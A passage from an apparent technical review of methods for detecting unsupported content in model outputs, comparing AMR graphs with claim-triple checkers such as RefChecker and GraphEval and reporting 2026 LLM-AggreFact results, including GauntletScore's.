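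An external graph also lets a reviewer trace a mismatched date or role to a particular part of the sentence, whereas a model's explanation of its verdict may not reflect how it reached that verdict. But this helps only when the mismatches are real errors, and the evidence from Smatch and FactGraph-E suggests that many aren't.

### Claim triples

Language models can also build a simpler structure than an AMR graph. *RefChecker* (Hu, Ru and colleagues, 2024) uses one model to split a response into claim triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object. A second model, or an entailment classifier, then compares each triple with the source and labels it as supported, contradicted or impossible to verify. Triples with either of the last two labels are unsupported content.

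A claim triple is a statement that can be true or false by itself. For example, the Mueller summary might yield (Donald Trump, has said he will fire, Robert Mueller), which a checker can compare with the article's "has considered firing". A reader can't interpret an AMR triple such as ARG0(a, b) without looking up what a and b stand for.

| | AMR graph | Claim triples |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Concepts, numbered senses and labelled roles for the whole sentence | Short statements in ordinary words |
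| Who can inspect it | Someone who knows the notation | Anyone who can read the source |
| Comparison with the source | A program matches two graphs | A model reads the source text |
| Time to prepare | About 1.3 seconds per item for FactGraph-E, on four graphics cards | 1.7 to 8.7 seconds per response for RefChecker, before any checking |
| Common failures | Parser mistakes, synonyms, events that never happened | Lost times and conditions, mistakes by the checking model |

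The times come from different texts and hardware, so they don't establish that either method is faster. RefChecker's lower time is for a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, and its higher time is for GPT-4, which also has a fee for each use.

Hu and colleagues tested seven checkers on 2,100 responses, for which people had labelled about 11,000 triples. Splitting responses into triples clearly helped, raising macro-F1 by an average of 10 points over checking whole responses. Checking sentences raised it by 5 points, and checking short free-form claims by only about 1.5, partly because such claims overlap. These results are better evidence that structure helps than any of the experiments with AMR prompts, but triples are much simpler than AMR. Nawrath and colleagues had similarly found that AMR units never beat plain role triples.

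On tasks with a clean source document, including summarisation, RefChecker's best combination of commercial models had a correlation of .61 with human ratings of how much of a response was unsupported, compared with .40 for the best earlier method. Extracting triples from a response is easier than checking them against the source. GPT-4's extracted triples had an F1 score of 95% in a human check of 30 responses, but GPT-4 gave the right label to only 80% of the triples from tasks with a clean source.

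Hu and colleagues note that a triple can lose a qualifier such as a date. For example, (Trump, president of, US) was true in 2018 but not in 2022. An AMR graph would keep an explicit date, although it would lose the difference between "is" and "was". They also note that a checking model may rely on what it learned in training instead of on the source. Claude 2 often labelled unverifiable claims as contradicted for this reason. A program that only matches graphs has no such prior knowledge, which is an advantage when checking whether the source supports a claim, regardless of whether the claim is true.

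Sansford, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *GraphEval*, also represent a response as triples and check them with entailment models. This identifies the triples likely to be wrong, and improved balanced accuracy over applying the same entailment models directly. They also used the triples to correct the text, and report that this fixed most of the unsupported content. Malin and colleagues caution that fact triples are poor at representing knowledge that a text only implies, a weakness AMR shares.

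### The strongest checkers of 2026

LLM-AggreFact, the main public ranking of support checkers, combines 11 datasets of claims paired with source documents. Its test set has 29,320 claims, and its main score is the average balanced accuracy over the datasets. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) compared their system with the leaders as of 15 November 2026.

| Checker | Average of 11 datasets | CNN/DM | XSum |
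|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 79.5 | 76.5 | 75.0 |
| nimble-v4-max | 79.5 | 67.6 | 78.6 |
| Clef | 79.0 | 67.3 | 75.7 |
| Decider v1.2 | 78.7 | 65.5 | 77.9 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | 78.7 | 67.2 | 75.5 |
| d1-ultra | 78.5 | 63.9 | 77.6 |

The last five are "decision models", which answer a closed question with a probability instead of writing text. GauntletScore splits a claim into parts and sends questions about them to two decision models. If those models don't confidently agree that the claim is supported, it also sends questions to a general-purpose frontier model. It counts a contradiction only if two models find it. Hobbs and Hinson sell the system, but they fixed its design before the test and published its predictions.

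None of these checkers uses AMR. On a sample of about a tenth of the claims, the general-purpose model alone scored 79.6 with one question per claim, and the full GauntletScore system scored 80.0, a difference that chance could easily explain. Asking a strong model a plain question therefore works about as well as using the best specialised systems. Weaker models may need more help. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) added increasing numbers of errors to answers and found that small open models generally tracked the increase less well when simply asked to judge the answers than when used with other techniques.

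Text-based checkers still miss many unsupported news summaries. The full GauntletScore system caught 33 of the 57 unsupported CNN/DM summaries in the test, and one of its decision models caught 21 by itself. The errors that only the full system caught were mostly swapped sides, wrong times or quantities, and a writer whom the article never names. AMR represents all of these explicitly, so they would be a natural test for a graph-based check. However, AI agents classified these errors without human review, and Seo and colleagues' recheck of CNN/DM labels suggests that some of the "unsupported" summaries may be faithful.

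No AMR detector discussed here has been compared with models of this generation. Landes and colleagues compared CalamrFlow with nothing stronger than GPT-4o, and the strongest model compared with AMRFact was GPT-4 Turbo. AMRFact can be compared indirectly, because the benchmark's CNN/DM and XSum summaries are apparently almost the same ones that Qiu and colleagues used. AMRFact scored 72.3 on CNN/DM, higher than all five decision models, but 64.1 on XSum, more than 11 points below each of them. Its CNN/DM score also benefits from a cut-off tuned for that dataset. FactCG scored 73.8 there with a tuned cut-off, but a version of it scores only 70.1 on the public ranking.
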